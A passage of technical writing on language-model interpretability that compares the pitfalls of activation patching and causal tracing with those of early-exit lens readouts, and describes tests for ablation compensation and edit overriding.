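Restoring a vector can mislead in much the same way as reading it. Any layer that carries a fact passes the test, even one that only relays it, and restoring the last token at the last layer always succeeds, just as an exit there always matches the model. A patch's result depends on the corruption, the score and the number of layers changed together, much as an exit's result depends on the readout and the threshold. Averaging over prompts hides exceptions such as "Mitsubishi" in both cases. When a lens measures the outcome of an intervention, as it did for the words related to "Iron Man", its errors carry over into the causal result.

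Interventions introduce other errors because they change the network. They can create vectors that no real input produces. Later layers can compensate for an ablation, so the test misses information that the network normally uses. An edit can force an answer through a layer that had no part in the original one, which makes that layer look responsible. Exit accuracy doesn't change the network, but it can count information that the network doesn't use.

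Researchers can test for some of these errors directly. They can detect compensation by repeating an ablation while holding the later layers' outputs at their clean values. If the answer's logit then falls much further, the later layers had been making up for the loss. To detect overriding, they can make the same edit at layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact. If the edit works equally well there, its success is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.
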